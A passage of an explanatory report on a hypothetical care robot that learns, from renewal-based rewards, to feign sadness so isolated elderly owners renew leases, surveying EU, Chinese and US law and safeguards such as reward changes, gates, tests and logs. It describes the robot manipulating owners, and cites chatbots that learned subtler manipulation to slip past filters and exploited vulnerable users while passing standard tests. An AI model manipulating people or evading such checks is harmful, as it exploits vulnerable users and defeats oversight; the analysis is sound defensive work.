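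A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require a purposefully manipulative technique, so it would not help the company to argue that nobody planned the display. The robot would have to exploit a vulnerability that comes from the woman's age, so being 82 would not be enough. If the training had singled out isolated customers, the company could say that the robot responded to loneliness, which the article does not list. A regulator might answer that living alone with few visitors is a social situation. The case would be clearer for a customer with dementia who forgot from one day to the next that she had decided to end the lease.

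The February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* cover both bans in one chapter, on harmful manipulation, deception and exploitation. They help national regulators apply the law, but courts do not have to follow them.

The bans apply to anyone who places such a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The company would be liable, and so might a care home that leased the robots for its residents, but none of the money from fines would go to the customers. According to the website SAIG, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower figure, so a robot start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €700,000.

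Italy's data protection authority has already fined the developer of Replika, a companion app, under a different law. The €5 million fine was for the app's handling of personal data and its lack of age checks, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. A regulator could bring a similar case against a care robot's manufacturer over the robot's recordings, without having to prove manipulation.

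### Other European rules that could apply

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The robot could comply by introducing itself as a machine every morning and still feign sadness. Under the same article, anyone who deploys a system that infers emotions from faces or voices must tell the people exposed to it. The woman might then learn that the robot was reading her mood, but not that it had learned which moods precede a renewal.

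The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, will cover the robot as a machine. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), which compares American, EU and British policy on AI that acts in the physical world, describes the regulation's requirements as mainly physical, ranging from the materials a manufacturer uses to emergency stops and the risk of trapping someone inside a machine. The regulation does address machines with "self-evolving behaviour", and it forbids a machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. A lawyer could argue that appearing sad before a renewal is not part of a care robot's task, but a court would probably find this far-fetched in a law about accidents. A rule about moving parts also mentions psychological stress from interacting with a machine. Manufacturers must keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, but a robot's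 decision to lower its head would hardly count as safety-related.

Consumer law may fit the case better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU law from 2005, covers a consumer's decision to keep or give up a product as well as to buy it. It prohibits aggressive practices, which include using undue influence to impair a consumer's freedom of choice so much that she makes a decision she would not otherwise make. This prohibition does not require significant harm. When a practice foreseeably affects a group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, courts judge it by its effect on an average member of that group instead of on an average adult.

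The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if she doesn't buy. A salesman who pleaded with the woman in this way would break the law. The robot has no job to lose, so its plea falls outside the wording, although it appeals to the same feeling. A court would instead have to decide whether the company had exploited a position of power to put pressure on her. The company could argue that she was free to let the lease end. She could reply that the company had put a machine in her kitchen that she relied on for her medication, and that the machine asked her every morning to let it stay.

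If she won, she could seek compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract. A fine under the AI Act would give her none of these. National authorities can also impose penalties. In coordinated cases that affect several countries, the maximum penalty must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries.

The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, extend to software and to medically recognised psychological harm. A customer who developed depression because of her robot might therefore be able to sue its manufacturer. The rules would not help someone who had lost only money.

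The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and similar practices. Its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. A proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, which usually takes years.

### China's rules on human-like AI

Five Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as care or companionship. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, lists text, images, audio and video as examples of ways to deliver such a service.

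The measures probably cover the robot in the hypothetical case, although they never mention robots. It talks with its owner every morning, which is continuing interaction by audio. Calling it a housekeeper would not exempt it, because the measures exclude work assistants and customer service only where there is no continuing emotional interaction. A robot that only lowered its head and never spoke would be a harder case, because the list of forms of interaction is open-ended but does not include gesture.

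The company might also argue that its robot is a product and so falls outside the final rules, which refer only to services. The draft of December 2025, which Huanqiu's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025) reproduces, applied to "products or services". The argument would be unconvincing for a leased robot whose software the company keeps updating, but stronger for one that a customer bought outright and that ran without a connection. Before the final text appeared, Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that the draft would cause serious difficulties for start-ups that make AI toys, which suggests that observers did not read it as limited to apps.

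段 and colleagues think that a companion robot for older people would fall under several Chinese rules, since it interacts emotionally, may have a lifelike face and moves around a home. They do not think a body necessarily makes emotional manipulation more likely. They suggest that text or voice alone may leave users more room to project feelings onto a machine, while a visible robot limits the imagination. They argue that a body mostly adds physical danger and surveillance of private spaces. They offer no data for this, but it is a reasonable challenge to the idea that humanoids carry the highest relational risk.

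### Manipulation, dependence and exit under the Chinese measures

Article 8 forbids providers from using psychological manipulation to induce users to make unreasonable decisions that damage their lawful rights and interests. Unlike the EU's ban, it does not require significant harm and has no word like "purposefully". Someone would still have to show that a customer's decision to renew was unreasonable, which is difficult when the robot is useful. This would be much easier to show for a customer who was about to move in with her daughter and renewed only because the robot looked hurt than for one who depends on its reminders.

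Article 8 also prohibits pandering to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. This describes a flattering companion better than a sad one, but it might also apply to a robot that sighed whenever its owner left for the lunch club, because she might stop going.

Under Article 10, a provider may not make it a goal of its service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. The company in the case aims to raise renewals, and the sadness is a side effect. It would be at greater legal risk if it rewarded its robots for long conversations, since that would be hard to distinguish from encouraging dependence. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) quotes the law dean Chen Liang, who expects the rules to steer companies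 away from maximising engagement.

The rule on training data might do more to prevent feigned sadness from emerging. Unless another law provides otherwise, Article 16 requires a customer's separate consent before a provider trains a model on sensitive personal information from her conversations. 段 and colleagues believe that companies that used customers' data unless the customers opted out may have to change their practice. A robot's records of its owner's illnesses would probably count as sensitive, so a company could not freely use them to find out which customers give in when a robot seems sad. But an owner's renewal date, the length of her conversations and how often her doorbell rings might not count as sensitive, and that information could be enough to identify those customers.

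The measures promote companionship services for older people as well as protecting those who use them. Article 6 supports the orderly expansion of these services, and Article 15 requires providers to guide older users towards healthy use, display safety risks prominently and answer requests for help promptly. The company could meet these requirements while its robots continued to look sad. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the measures identify vulnerable groups too simply and should also consider a person's mental state. That would cover a bereaved 50-year-old, whom the age-based provisions miss.

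Every provider must make clear that users are dealing with an AI, not a person. After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must also remind users how long they have been using the service. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation it applies to everyone. It is also unclear how to count two hours of continuous use for a robot that is in the house all day and talks for ten minutes at a time.

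Article 19 seems to prohibit the pleading found in companion apps. When a user asks to leave, by voice or otherwise, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep her there. A robot that begged its owner not to switch it off would also break this rule. But the robot in the hypothetical case acts weeks before the lease ends, when the user hasn't asked to leave, and the article may not cover ending a lease. The robot's early plea could therefore be legal, even though a last-minute plea would not be.

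Providers must carry out a safety assessment before they launch a service or add a related function, and submit it to the provincial internet regulator. The assessment covers training data and the protection of older users. Providers must also carry out an assessment when new technology significantly changes the service, or when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A display of sadness that emerged gradually over many updates might never trigger a new assessment, and a fleet of a few thousand robots would be far below the user thresholds.

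Responsibility falls on the provider, but 董 and 汪 complain that the measures do not define "provider" clearly enough. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. The distinction would matter if the robot's manufacturer licensed a language model from another company that had trained it to be clingy.

Where no other law sets a penalty, authorities can issue a warning, order changes within a deadline and suspend new registrations. If the company refuses to comply or the violation is serious, they can stop the service and fine the company between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine rises to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000 by Latham & Watkins' conversion) if the violation harms someone's life or health. The 15 extra renewals in the invented example were worth about $45,000, so a company would fear the order to stop much more than the fine. A foreign company might face neither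 penalty, because Latham & Watkins think the measures are unlikely to extend to providers based abroad.

After the rules took effect, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed intimate role-play from some of their chatbots, according to Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent*. They were responding to the ban on virtual partners for minors, and their changes do not show how regulators would treat a robot that saddens an adult.

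### China's draft standards for humanoids

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft of what would be the country's first mandatory national standards on the ethics of humanoid robots, according to HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*. The ministry drafted them with input from the manufacturers Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech, and said that no foreign government or international body had anything similar. It gave the public until 9 December to comment, and the standards are not yet in force.

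Langley reports in *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* that the draft would limit what it calls "excessive emotional companionship". A humanoid would have to identify itself as artificial each time someone switched it on, and periodically afterwards. It could not initiate intimate contact without explicit consent, and it would need a physical or digital control that turned off emotional interaction with one click. The woman could then turn off the sadness and keep the tablet reminders, if she recognised the sadness as a function rather than the robot's character.

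The draft's wording will determine how far it covers sadness that a robot has learned to display. Antena 3's *China le interzice cetățenilor să se îndrăgostească de roboții umanoizi*, which draws on a Financial Times report, describes a ban on robots that intentionally cause attachment. If the final text requires intent, the company could again answer that it had none. A soft doll such as Hyodol would presumably fall outside standards for humanoids, although it appears more dependent on its owner than most humanoids do.

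The draft could also change the commercial motive. The ministry wants companionship and safety functions, particularly those for older people, to remain available without payment, according to TRT Haber's *Çin, insanların robotlara aşık olmasını önlemek için yeni kurallar hazırladı*. If a company had to keep the breakfast conversations going after a customer stopped paying, its robot could no longer truthfully say it would miss them. The reports don't explain how this would work for a leased robot that the company can collect. In ethical guidelines issued earlier in 2026, China's science ministry had already advised developers not to optimise humanoids for longer use or deeper attachment. This advice comes closer than any of the binding rules to addressing the cause of the problem in the hypothetical case, which is the measure a company chooses to train on.

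### American law

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so the laws that would mainly apply to the robot are state laws on companion chatbots and older consumer protection law. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. The definition does not require a screen. The law exempts stand-alone voice assistants, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to elicit emotional responses from users. A robot that talks with its owner every day and says it will miss them would not qualify.

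Coverage under SB 243 would not help the woman much, because the law does not prohibit emotional manipulation of adults. Companies must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and give minors extra protection. Someone injured by a violation can sue for her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. But the company could meet all these requirements and keep the sad display, so the woman could not sue under SB 243 over the display alone.

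New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and discussing personal matters. The care robot would probably meet that definition too. The law requires a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. It also requires that users be reminded, at the start and every three hours in longer interactions, that the companion is not human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations. Like California's law, it does not ban a robot from looking hurt.

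The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive commercial practices whatever technology a company uses. The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog argued in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots* (2015) that this made it the best agency to protect people who buy robots. It already had experience regulating how companies communicate, organise themselves and design their products, all of which affect what a robot does to its owner.

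To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is important enough to affect their decisions. It need not prove intent. If a company aims a practice at older people, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The robot's statement that it will miss their breakfasts could mislead someone who thinks it has feelings. The company would reply that reasonable adults know a machine does not miss anyone. The hidden purpose of the sadness seems a better basis for a case, because a customer would want to know that the robot acts sad when her lease is ending and that this raises renewals.

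A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A small loss to many people can be substantial. The woman could avoid the fees by declining to renew, so a finding of unfairness depends largely on whether she could reasonably resist a display she did not know was a sales technique. For a first violation, the FTC can usually obtain an order to stop but not a fine. A company that ignores such an order risks penalties.

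In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect users and how they make money from engagement. The FTC did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing, but its inquiry covered the link between attachment and revenue that matters in the hypothetical case.

Customers can also sue under general product liability law. In a Florida case about an AI companion from Character.AI, described by 段 and colleagues, a federal judge declined at an early stage to treat a language model's output as automatically protected by the constitutional right to free speech. The judge also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, as opposed to the ideas it expressed, to proceed. A lawyer for a robot's owner could use the same distinction to challenge the decision to train the robot on lease renewals rather than what the robot said. However, the Florida case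 followed a teenager's death, and American courts are much less willing to award damages for guilt and unwanted lease fees.

### How much of the gap on attachment remains

In 2025, Perlo and colleagues compared policy in the United States, the EU and Britain, rating how well existing rules for conventional robots, autonomous vehicles and virtual agents addressed 12 kinds of risk. They found a significant lack of governance in all three categories for five of the risks, including human attachment. They discussed the AI Act's ban on manipulation under the heading of information, and thought the Act's protection of fundamental rights would need more detail to deal with unhealthy attachment.

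That gap is smaller now, mostly because of China, which their comparison left out. The Chinese measures name emotional dependence as a harm in itself, and the draft standards would do the same for humanoids. California and New York have begun to regulate AI companions, but mainly by requiring disclosure and suicide prevention. Some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as high-risk, according to 段 and colleagues. That would give the makers more duties without banning attachment or feigned emotion.

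None of the binding laws described here expressly forbids a company from rewarding its robots for renewals. China's measures come closest, because they limit the goals a provider may set and its use of sensitive data in training, and require a safety assessment before launch. The American and European rules on manipulation and unfair practices mostly apply to the robots' resulting behavior, so a customer or regulator would usually have to notice the display of sadness before anyone could act.

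| Law | Does it cover the hypothetical robot? | Hardest element to prove |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Yes | Significant harm |
| EU AI Act, ban on exploiting vulnerability | Yes, if the robot exploits age, disability or social situation | Significant harm, and that the robot exploited age and not just loneliness |
| EU AI Act, disclosure | Yes | Any breach, since the owner knows it is a machine |
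| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Yes | That a sad display is a safety risk |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Yes, as a sales practice | Undue influence |
| China's measures on human-like AI | Probably | That renewing was an unreasonable decision |
| China's draft standards for humanoids | If it is a humanoid, once they are in force | Possibly an intention to cause attachment |
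| California's SB 243 | Probably | Any breach, since feigned sadness is not banned |
| New York's companion law | Probably | Any breach, for the same reason |
| US federal consumer protection law | Yes | That reasonable customers are misled or cannot avoid the harm |

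## Safeguards against manipulative emotional behaviour

The most reliable way to stop a care robot from learning to feign sadness is probably to stop rewarding it for renewals, or for anything else that a show of sadness can increase. Other safeguards can block the behaviour, warn the owner or help outsiders detect it, but they are much weaker if training still encourages it. The evidence for all these safeguards is mostly indirect, because it comes from chatbots, short experiments and expert judgement rather than from robots that had learned to manipulate their owners.

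### What the robot is rewarded for

In the invented example with 1,000 customers, the sad display raises renewals among isolated customers from 80% to 95%, an average gain of 0.15 renewals for each isolated customer who sees it. If the company takes renewals out of the reward, the display no longer increases the reward. A robot might still look sad because its language model imitates people, but training would not make this more common or direct it at isolated customers.

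Removing renewals from a robot's training objective achieves little if the objective still includes a proxy for them, such as conversation length, ratings or a model's estimate of who will renew. All of these can rise when a robot pleads. Renewals can also still influence the robot's behaviour if managers release whichever version of the software keeps the most customers. The people who choose between versions should therefore not see renewal figures either, although their colleagues could still use them to set prices or plan repairs. This would be hard for a start-up, since its investors probably watch renewals closely.

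The company also has to reward something other than renewals. It could reward the robot when its owner takes her tablets, but the robot might then learn to look hurt when she refuses them. It could instead have a person phone customers a few months after they renew, ask whether they are glad they did, and base the reward on their answers. The answers would be as rare and as late as renewals, and a very attached owner might say yes whatever had happened. But someone who renewed out of pity could say so, which the company could not learn from renewal figures.

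A company that insisted on rewarding renewals could subtract a penalty, measured in renewals and applied at most once per customer, when its software detected a distress display. If displays gain 0.15 renewals per customer and the software detects all of them, any penalty above 0.15 outweighs the gain. If it detects only half of them, the average penalty is halved, so the full penalty must exceed 0.30. In general, when a display gains *g* renewals per customer and the software detects a share *d* of displays, the penalty *P* must satisfy *dP* > *g*.

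| Share of displays detected | Penalty needed to remove the display |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 0.15 of a renewal |
| 50% | More than 0.30 |
| 25% | More than 0.60 |
| 10% | More than 1.50 |

This calculation assumes that the software misses displays at random. If it always misses the same kind, no penalty is large enough. Suppose it recognises a lowered head but not a long pause before "goodnight", and the pause raises renewals among isolated customers by five percentage points. Training will remove the lowered head and keep the pause. The company will still gain five renewals from its 100 isolated customers, down from 15, but its records will show no distress displays, so the remaining manipulation will be harder to find.

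Williams and colleagues tried to fix their manipulative chatbots by adding safety training or by having another language model filter out problematic conversations. Both methods helped in some settings but backfired in others, and sometimes the chatbots learned subtler manipulation.

Large penalties also increase the effect of false alarms. A robot might speak softly because its owner is talking about her late husband, and the software might mistake the robot's tone for distress. If the software wrongly flags such sympathy for 10% of the customers who receive it, a penalty of 1.50 lowers the average reward by the equivalent of 0.15 renewals per customer. Training would then remove the sympathy unless it raised renewals by more than that.

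Penalising a robot for looking sad works much better once its reward no longer depends on renewals or their proxies. Looking sad then gains the robot nothing, so a small penalty is enough to discourage the displays of sadness that the software detects, and training does not favour the displays it misses.

### Rules for the robot's behaviour

A company can also restrict what its robots do regardless of their training, for example by forbidding any display of distress when the owner says goodbye, switches the robot off, makes a payment or asks about ending the lease. This would stop the kind of pleading found in companion apps. But the robot in the hypothetical case lowers its head at breakfast, weeks before the lease ends, so the rule would also have to cover the period before a renewal. Even then, a robot that seemed needy for the rest of the year could leave its owner feeling responsible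 for it.

A broader rule would allow the robot to express only real states of the machine. It could droop when its battery was low, or say that it was stuck when a wheel jammed. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the findings of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, which collected 50 responses to a survey about humanoids. Respondents wanted a robot to communicate what it was about to do, what condition it was in, and what it had noticed about its task and surroundings, none of which requires it to look lonely.

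A robot that expresses only its true states can still put pressure on people. If its battery runs down every evening, it might droop just as its owner goes to bed, and she might feel guilty about leaving it. A battery light would give her the same information without suggesting that the robot was suffering.

These rules need software to enforce them, preferably separate from the language model that produces the conversation. One example, described by Meng and Cruz (2026) in *Initiation Safety*, is a gate that controls whether ARI, a humanoid made by PAL Robotics, may speak first to someone at a doorway. Until the gate opens, the robot can only wait or turn its head or body towards the person, and the language model does not run. Meng and Cruz argue that a high engagement score means someone seems receptive, and that developers should not treat it as permission to act.

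Meng and Cruz's gate still uses the engagement score, but combines it with signs such as sustained attention before letting the robot speak. In a replay of one recorded encounter, the gate waited about ten seconds, while a robot that relied on the score alone would have spoken after about three. Meng and Cruz propose a user study but report no results.

A care robot could have a gate that checks each sentence and gesture before the robot performs it, and blocks lines such as "I'll miss our breakfasts" in the weeks before the lease is due for renewal. The gate would need to know the renewal date, but if the robot's language model were not given it, the robot could not time its sadness to the renewal unless its user mentioned when the lease ended. The gate could only block what it recognised. If the company kept training the robot to secure renewals with the gate in place, the robot would learn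 to express sadness in ways the gate did not block.

The company could also keep the robot out of the renewal. A member of staff could write to the customer, then phone her or meet her away from the robot, with a relative present if she wanted. If she asked the robot about her lease, it would give her only the phone number. She could then decide without the robot looking at her. But this would not undo the effect of the robot acting sad at breakfast for weeks beforehand, and a salesperson on commission could also plead with her. Paying staff the same whether or not customers renewed would help, as would letting customers cancel without charge in the first month after renewal.

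Robots could also have a setting that lets owners turn off emotional displays. Andriella and colleagues call such choices customisation, and point out that they are more transparent than changes a robot makes by itself. But they warn that customisation takes effort and disadvantages people who lack technical skill, time or confidence. The owners who most need the setting might therefore be the least likely to find it, so it seems safer to sell the robot with displays of need switched off.

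### The cost of a flat robot

Making robots less emotional could harm people who benefit from their warmth, for example if a companion robot ignored its owner's grief. A member of the IEEE study group interviewed 12 people in the United States, none of them engineers, and found that they wanted humanoids to show empathy. They mentioned eye contact, natural pauses and the ability to notice fear, pain or confusion in a person's face and voice. They also wanted the arm and hand movements of care robots to show empathy. Twelve interviews can't show how common these wishes are, and the survey respondents disagreed about whether a human-like appearance is comforting or disturbing.

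Some rules against simulated feeling are broader than they need to be. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) assessed the risks of an imaginary robot teddy bear and suggested that its chatbot avoid language that implies feelings, such as "I like you" and "why are you sad?". The second example asks about the child's feelings and does not claim that the robot has any. A care robot that could not ask such questions would lose the attentiveness that nursing-home residents in Zhong and Schmiedel's study wanted.

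A narrower rule would forbid the robot from claiming that it needs or misses its owner. The robot could still ask about her bad hip, remember her sister's name and sound cheerful in the morning. The Surrey and Cardiff research on companion apps gives this rule some support, since it linked apparent need, but not apparent warmth, to greater vulnerability.

Even the narrower rule would take something away from some people. A Hyodol doll could not tell an owner who misses being needed that it had had a nightmare, so she could not comfort it. A possible compromise is to let a robot ask for small favours unrelated to its feelings, such as choosing a song or teaching it a recipe. Its owner could then help without becoming responsible for the robot's happiness, though this might not satisfy her wish to be needed.

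### What disclosure changes

Many owners already know that their robot is a machine, so reminding them may do little to protect them. Some people left the begging NAO on although they could see that it was a robot, and the two people most attached to Pepper called its emotions deceptive. Neither study tested reminders, but both suggest that people can know what a machine is and still respond to its emotions.

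Reminders that a machine has no feelings could help people who believe it does. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports a survey of 1,009 British teenagers who used AI companions. Nearly a quarter believed that AI can feel, but 77% knew that it cannot, so a reminder would tell most of them nothing new. The survey also found that 56% believed AI companions can genuinely think. Older people who live with robots might answer differently.

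Telling people the purpose of a robot's behaviour may protect them better than telling them what the robot is. An owner who knew that her robot looked sad because this helps the company sell leases might resist the display, just as people who sense manipulation respond less to a companion app's appeals to curiosity. But a company that knows its robots look sad for this reason should remove the display rather than disclose its purpose.

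The timing of a disclosure probably matters too. Chinese and New York rules require reminders after two or three hours of continuous use, which may have little to do with when an owner decides whether to renew. The company could instead briefly explain in its renewal letter that the robot will not be lonely or afraid if she returns it, and that staff will clean it and lease it to someone else. This might ease the kind of pity some people felt for NAO. The explanation would be better coming from a person, because the robot's gentle voice might undercut it.

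McStay chaired the group behind IEEE 7014.1, a set of recommendations on AI companions. It draws on his distinction between weak empathy, detecting and responding to emotion without feeling anything, and strong empathy, the human kind, which includes feeling and a sense of responsibility. Under the recommendations, a company should explain at the start that its product has only weak empathy, and repeat this in long sessions. It should also mark replies that simulate support, look for early signs of dependency, and direct distressed users to human help.

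Some of these measures would be awkward on a robot. A robot without a screen would have to mark simulated support with a light or a tone, and its owner would soon ignore the signal if it accompanied every supportive remark. A person with dementia might forget by the next morning that the robot feels nothing, and being told again every day could upset her without protecting her.

Monitoring owners for signs of dependency creates another risk, because a company could use the same information to identify the customers who are easiest to pressure. The robot should therefore send any warning to someone the owner has chosen, such as a nurse or a daughter. The company should keep the warnings away from its sales staff and out of its training data.

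### Testing the robot itself

Outsiders can buy a robot and test it without its maker's permission. For *Promises, Promises* (Gunawan, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025), researchers bought four social robots, Eilik, Miko 3, Moxie and Vector 2.0, which cost between $139 and $800. They collected 174 claims from the makers' websites, packaging and manuals, then tested 64 of them by using the robots. Of the claims they could test, 98% were at least minimally true. They also read 168 customer reviews, some of which complained that the robots were hard to operate or performed poorly.

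The researchers compared the robots with their makers' claims and did not look for manipulative design. A robot could meet every claim and still make its owner feel guilty. A similar team could test for manipulation by adapting the method of De Freitas and colleagues, who said goodbye to companion apps hundreds of times and classified the replies. With a robot, the testers would also put on a coat, reach for the off switch, miss a payment and ask to end the lease. They would have to film the robot and measure its head angle and speech rate, because a transcript would miss much of the display in the hypothetical case.

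Testing only the language model on a computer might also underestimate the robot's influence. Andriella and colleagues cite an experiment in which children felt significantly more empathy for a physical robot than for the same robot on a screen. In another study, people trusted a robot and a smart speaker about equally, but after a failure they were more willing to keep using the robot. The second finding is especially relevant to renewals because it suggests people may give a robot more chances than they give a speaker.

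A simple farewell test could easily miss the sad display. If testers said goodbye 200 times and never saw it, the robot might still produce it in up to about 1.5% of goodbyes. Testing a new robot in a laboratory would also leave out conditions that might trigger the display, such as a lonely owner or a lease about to end. To simulate them, testers would need the company to let them change the robot's date and load an invented history of several months in someone's home.

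They could then have the robot hold the same conversations with two simulated owners who differed only in how many visitors they had, once near the renewal date and once long before it. Suppose the robot looked sad in 10% of conversations with the isolated owner near renewal and in 2% in each of the other three conditions. About 140 conversations per condition would usually be enough to detect the difference. Such matched tests matter because the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained did well on standard tests while exploiting a small group of users.

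Tests with simulated owners are limited by the testers' idea of who is vulnerable. A robot might have learned in training to recognise a sign of vulnerability that nobody thought of, such as a television left on all night. A company could also train its robots to pass a test that it knew in advance, so the testers would have to keep some of their conversations secret.

### Logs, outside access and incident reports

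Testing before a robot's release will not catch it if it learns to feign sadness later. Winfield and Winkle recommended that the robot bear contain a secure data logger, which they call an ethical black box. If the bear harmed a child, physically or psychologically, investigators could find out what it had done. The logger would keep only the last few hours of data, which might be enough to explain a fall, but not feigned sadness that builds up over the weeks before a renewal.

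A care robot's log would need to cover at least a whole lease. It could record when the robot showed distress, in what form, what had just happened and which version of the software was running. An investigator could then compare the times when the robot showed distress with payments, renewal dates and calls about cancellation. The log would not need to record what anyone said, although it would reveal something about when the user was at home.

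If a robot looked sad more often near the end of a lease, the pattern would be hard to see in one home. Suppose it normally looks sad about once a week, but twice a week in the last four weeks. Its log for those weeks would show about eight displays instead of four, but a robot that still averaged one a week would show eight or more by chance about one time in 20. Across 100 homes, there would be about 800 displays instead of 400, which chance could not plausibly explain. The company could run this check after every update. Outsiders could run it too, but only with logs from many homes. A regulator or approved researcher could analyse these on the company's own computers without learning customers' names.

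Incident reports could record effects on owners that the logs miss. A log might show that a robot looked sad every Tuesday, but a daughter could report that her mother had stopped going to her Tuesday lunch club because she didn't like to leave the robot. Relatives and visiting carers should be able to file reports too, since an owner may not see anything wrong. Reports would probably reveal crude pleading quickly, but they would be less useful for detecting a subtle display that owners found touching. An independent body that received the reports and could demand the logs would be better placed to investigate than the manufacturer, which profits from the renewals.

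### An ethical risk assessment, worked through

Safety engineers look for hazards before a product goes on sale, judge how serious they are and change the design. Ethical risk assessment applies the same process to psychological and social harm. The best-known guide for robots is BS 8611, which the British standards body BSI first published in 2016. Winfield and Winkle think it is almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. The standard defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being, society or the environment. A hazard is something that could cause such harm, and the risk is the likelihood of that harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

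The 2016 edition of BS 8611 lists 20 hazards, including deception, addiction and anthropomorphism, in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) is a revised edition intended to make ethical risks easier to identify.

The robot bear that Winfield and Winkle assessed connects to the internet, recognises its owner's face, tells stories and sings. Parents can also watch, listen and speak through it. Winfield and Winkle identified 13 hazards and gave each a risk level and a remedy. Five of them are especially relevant to relational risk.

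| Hazard | Level | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| The child plays with the bear obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Explore a function in which the bear "needs to sleep" |
| The child believes that the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Avoid language that suggests feelings |
| The child cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | Signal when they are, and use their own voices |
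| The parents rely on the bear to mind the child | High | Remove the child-minding function |
| Nobody can investigate harm because the bear keeps no records | High | Build in a local data logger |

In their assessment, Winfield and Winkle recommended not only adding warnings but also removing a feature that parents might have paid for. But two of their remedies conflict. A robot bear that says it needs to sleep claims a need it does not have, and a child might worry that she has tired it out. Saying "Playtime is over" would limit her play without the pretence.

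None of the 13 hazards comes from how the manufacturer makes money, although BS 8611 has a commercial category. For the care robot in the hypothetical case, the manufacturer's business model would be the first thing to assess. Such an assessment might begin as follows, with levels that are only rough judgements.

| Hazard | Possible harm | Level | Change to the design or service |
|---|---|---|---|
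| The company rewards robots for renewals or a proxy | The robot learns to put emotional pressure on customers | High | Remove renewals and their proxies from the reward |
| The robot appears to need its owner | She stays at home or renews out of guilt | Medium | Forbid claims of need and distress displays |
| One robot provides both company and tablet reminders | She cannot afford to give it up | High | Offer a separate reminder device before each renewal |
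| The robot's behaviour changes with each update | Nobody notices a new display | High | Repeat the tests and check the logs after every update |

An assessment can only include hazards that someone thinks of. Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that the process is subjective and that psychological hazards, such as trusting a robot too much, have no agreed measures. They recommend repeating the assessment throughout the product's life and involving psychologists or social scientists and a wide range of users. A team that had never asked what its robots were rewarded for could omit the first row of this table and still believe its assessment was complete. Winfield and other colleagues later applied the method to Purrble, a commercially available robot toy.

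### Voluntary standards

All of these standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or customer requires them. They also differ in how far they would address a robot's displays of sadness.

| Standard | Subject | Relevance to feigned sadness |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611:2023 | Ethical hazards of robots | Covers deception and commercial hazards, as guidance |
| IEEE 7014-2024 | AI that imitates empathy | Covers the kind of behaviour, in general terms |
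| IEEE 7014.1-2026 | AI companions and assistants | Recommends against manipulation and engagement tricks |
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Could help to explain a display, but does not ban it |
| ISO 13482 | Safety of personal care and service robots | Mainly concerns physical safety |

IEEE's *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024) gives guidance on developing, using and decommissioning systems that imitate aspects of human empathy. IEEE says the standard is meant to protect users from bias, abuse or exploitation.

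IEEE 7014.1 is more specific and fits the hypothetical case best. Its 29 recommendations cover a product from first concept to decommissioning. According to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, developers should avoid manipulation, flattery and engagement tricks, and should design for well-being instead of time spent in an app. A company that followed this advice would not reward its robots for long conversations.

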